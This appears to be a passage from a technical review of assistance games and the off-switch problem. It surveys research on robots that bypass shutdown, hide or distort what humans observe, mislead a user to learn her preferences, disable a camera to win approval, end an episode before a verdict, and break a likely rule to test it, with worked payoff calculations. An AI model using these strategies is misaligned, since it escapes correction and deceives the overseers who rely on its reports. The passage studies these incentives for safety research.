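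Carey argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and that works even if the reward function, the prior or the list of actions is wrong. The robot should also have a slight incentive to keep the module and none to damage or evade it. Carey thinks such a system could fit within the assistance game framework, but doesn't construct one.

### Replies to Carey

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether this behaviour is a feature or a bug. Milli and colleagues support calling it a feature with a theorem that a robot with the correct posterior loses nothing on average by departing from the human's instructions. Carey accepts the theorem but replies that the robot's posterior is incorrect in exactly the cases for which people want a shutdown button. *Human Control* (2023) makes a similar point, that an inaccurate prior limits the ability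 of instructions to correct important errors.

Milli and colleagues also proposed a check for wrong models. The robot obeys the human for a fixed number of steps, then tests how well its model predicts her instructions, and continues to obey if the predictions are poor. Carey describes a robot that passes this test and still fails. If the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, its predictions look perfect while the human is choosing the good one. When the robot starts choosing for itself, it may always perform the bad one. A delivery robot that confused the desk with a neighbouring counter could pass the same test.

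*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that the off-switch result can fail even when the robot's model is right. In its example, the game has 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, worth −1 and 1. When the robot proposes the bad action, the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that the action is bad, but it stays on to propose the other. Adding a third reply, "wait", solves this, because a human who still says "shut down" must think that no action is worth taking. The paper also shows that deference weakens if the human makes mistakes or if asking takes effort, since a robot that asked permission to pick up every mug would be useless.

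In a comment on that post, someone who advised on the project replies to Carey that any method can fail if the designer implements it wrongly, though some methods are more fragile than others. The commenter adds that the framework's originators never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. The commenter wants a robot that asks when it is uncertain and whose uncertainty is calibrated, but a missing rule or a flipped sign destroys that calibration. Another reply in the thread recommends including many different models in the hypothesis space. The "none of these" candidate is a small version of this. It would catch the mail room case but not the sign error, because a robot with the sign error still reads the evidence about A and B correctly.

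Later work has changed the information each side has. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing a human of bounded rationality leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain, so uncertainty is necessary there but not sufficient. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational human if each of them knows something the other doesn't. In their example, an assistant has code that works on only one version of an operating system, and only the human knows which version she has. The payoffs are:

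| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the human doesn't know which code it has, so she allows the code to run only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. Under the best plan, the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, and the average payoff is 1.75. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. In the delivery example, the robot has this kind of private information whenever the recipient can't see whether it has already been to the desk.

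### Interfering with what the human sees

An assistant with private information may also have an incentive to change what the human sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) say that an action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but leave the human better informed. They study reward parameters, not temporal formulas, and prove that an assistant that fully shares the human's objective can still have three incentives to interfere.

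An assistant may have an incentive to hide information from the user as a way of passing on something it knows. In one example, a user lists the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on her machine. If it can't send her a message, its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions. Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if the assistant has no private information or has an unlimited channel for telling her what it knows.

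An assistant may have an incentive to mislead a user in order to learn her preferences. Suppose she is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, and the assistant needs to know whether she prefers ordinary or graphics processors for a later job. If she simply picks her favourite, her choice won't reveal this, but the assistant can make one of the computers look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. She could avoid this by using her choice as a code for her preference, but people rarely do. If she and the assistant can communicate without limit in both directions, the incentive disappears.

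The assistant may also have an incentive to hide information to protect the human from her own mistakes. Suppose that one of two command options is useless and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual tells her which option is better and by how much, while a short summary tells her only which is better. If she is noisily rational, she often chooses wrongly when she knows that the difference is only 1. At the noise level used in this example, she earns an average of about 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so the assistant hides the manual. This can happen even if neither side has private information.

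They measured the first and third incentives in a simulated choice between five products. The value of each product was the sum of two random numbers. The human saw one number for each product, and the assistant saw the other for some of them. The assistant could hide products, and the human chose from the rest with some noise. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which amounted to choosing for her. When she was more rational, hiding too many wasted what she knew. An assistant with no private information did worse with each additional product it hid. The more private information the assistant had, the more products it was best to hide. These results come from 30,000 simulated trials per setting, with no human participants.

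Emmons and colleagues note that interference isn't necessarily deception. If the user knows that the assistant hides only incompatible versions, she learns more from the shortened list than she would from the full one. They prove that if the definition of interference accounts for what she can infer from the assistant's policy, some optimal pair of policies never interferes. Showing her a false choice of computers is harder to defend, because it works only if she believes the display. Hiding the manual helps her, but relies on the assistant's estimate of how often she makes mistakes. They suggest telling users when interference occurs and letting them override it.

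The delivery robot could have the third incentive. Suppose the recipient answers correctly 90% of the time when the robot sends only a short question, but only 75% when it also sends a map of the building. Leaving out the map is worth 0.147 and seems harmless, especially if the recipient can ask for it.

Interference is much more dangerous when the robot's payoff depends on her verdict. Suppose a camera shows her whether the robot has been to the desk, and she approves the run if the camera is off. If the score is her approval, the robot can turn off the camera, go straight to her and score 1, while obeying the true rule only 30% of the time. If the score depends on the true rule, the robot gains nothing by turning off the camera. Similarly, Emmons and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training on human approval can reward an assistant for hiding error messages, but in one of their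 games with a shared objective, the best assistant turns error logging back on so that the user won't run an experiment on a failed installation.

### Ending the run before the verdict

Temporal rules give a robot another way to avoid evidence, because many verdicts are possible only at the end of a run. The closest published case is another version of the grid studied by Armstrong and colleagues. Both parents would say "doctor", and the agent can predict this. Until it asks, however, the learning process gives it half of each career's reward, so it goes straight to the money without asking, which ends the episode. It scores 4.9 under this mixed reward. Under the "doctor" reward the parents would have given, it scores −0.1, and it could have scored 0.9 by going to the stethoscope.

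Suppose the delivery episode stays open for a minute after the robot delivers via the desk, so the recipient can give a verdict that is right 90% of the time. The robot can close the episode early. If the designer scores the run by the most probable rule, closing early scores 0.95. Leaving the episode open scores 0.61 on average, because with probability 0.34 the recipient rejects the run, which makes B the most probable rule. If the designer instead weights the score by each rule's probability, the average is 0.65 either way. This calculation and the ones below are inferences from the delivery model, not published results.

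The designer can prevent the robot from ending the episode, but even a correct score doesn't give the robot a reason to wait for a verdict on a delivery it has already made, so it will leave if waiting carries any penalty. The payoff therefore has to include later deliveries under the same rule. With 19 deliveries left, the verdict is worth about 4.1.

### Breaking a rule to test it

Including later deliveries gives the robot a reason to experiment. Suppose A has probability 0.3 and B has 0.7, and there are 20 deliveries to make. The robot can't call anyone and never sees its scores, but a clerk at the desk always protests if the rule is B. Going straight to the recipient every time has an expected score of 14. If the robot visits the desk on the first run, it expects only 0.25 from that run, but it then knows the rule and can expect 0.985 from each of the other 19, for a total of 18.97.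 Visiting the desk first is the better plan whenever there are at least three deliveries, even though it breaks B, the rule the robot considers more likely.

The robot treats a breach of rule B as one lost delivery, and gives up one delivery to improve the rest. It does this without any bonus for information or error in the model. A penalty of one delivery may be right for a trivial rule. But if B exists because the clerk must never see the package, a single visit could do lasting damage, and the payoff should include that damage. In this example, the robot stops testing only when the extra harm from breaking B exceeds the value of about seven deliveries.

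Other evidence can make the test unnecessary. If the recipient always told the truth and the robot could call her without penalty, calling first would be worth 19.7. A single answer that is right 90% of the time would also make the test unnecessary. After hearing "B", the robot expects 19.09 from going straight to her every time and 18.95 from testing the rule at the desk first, so it doesn't test. After hearing "A", it goes to the desk because A is now the more probable rule. The designer could also forbid the robot to break a probable rule just to gain information. In this example, that restriction would lower the robot's expected total by about 5.
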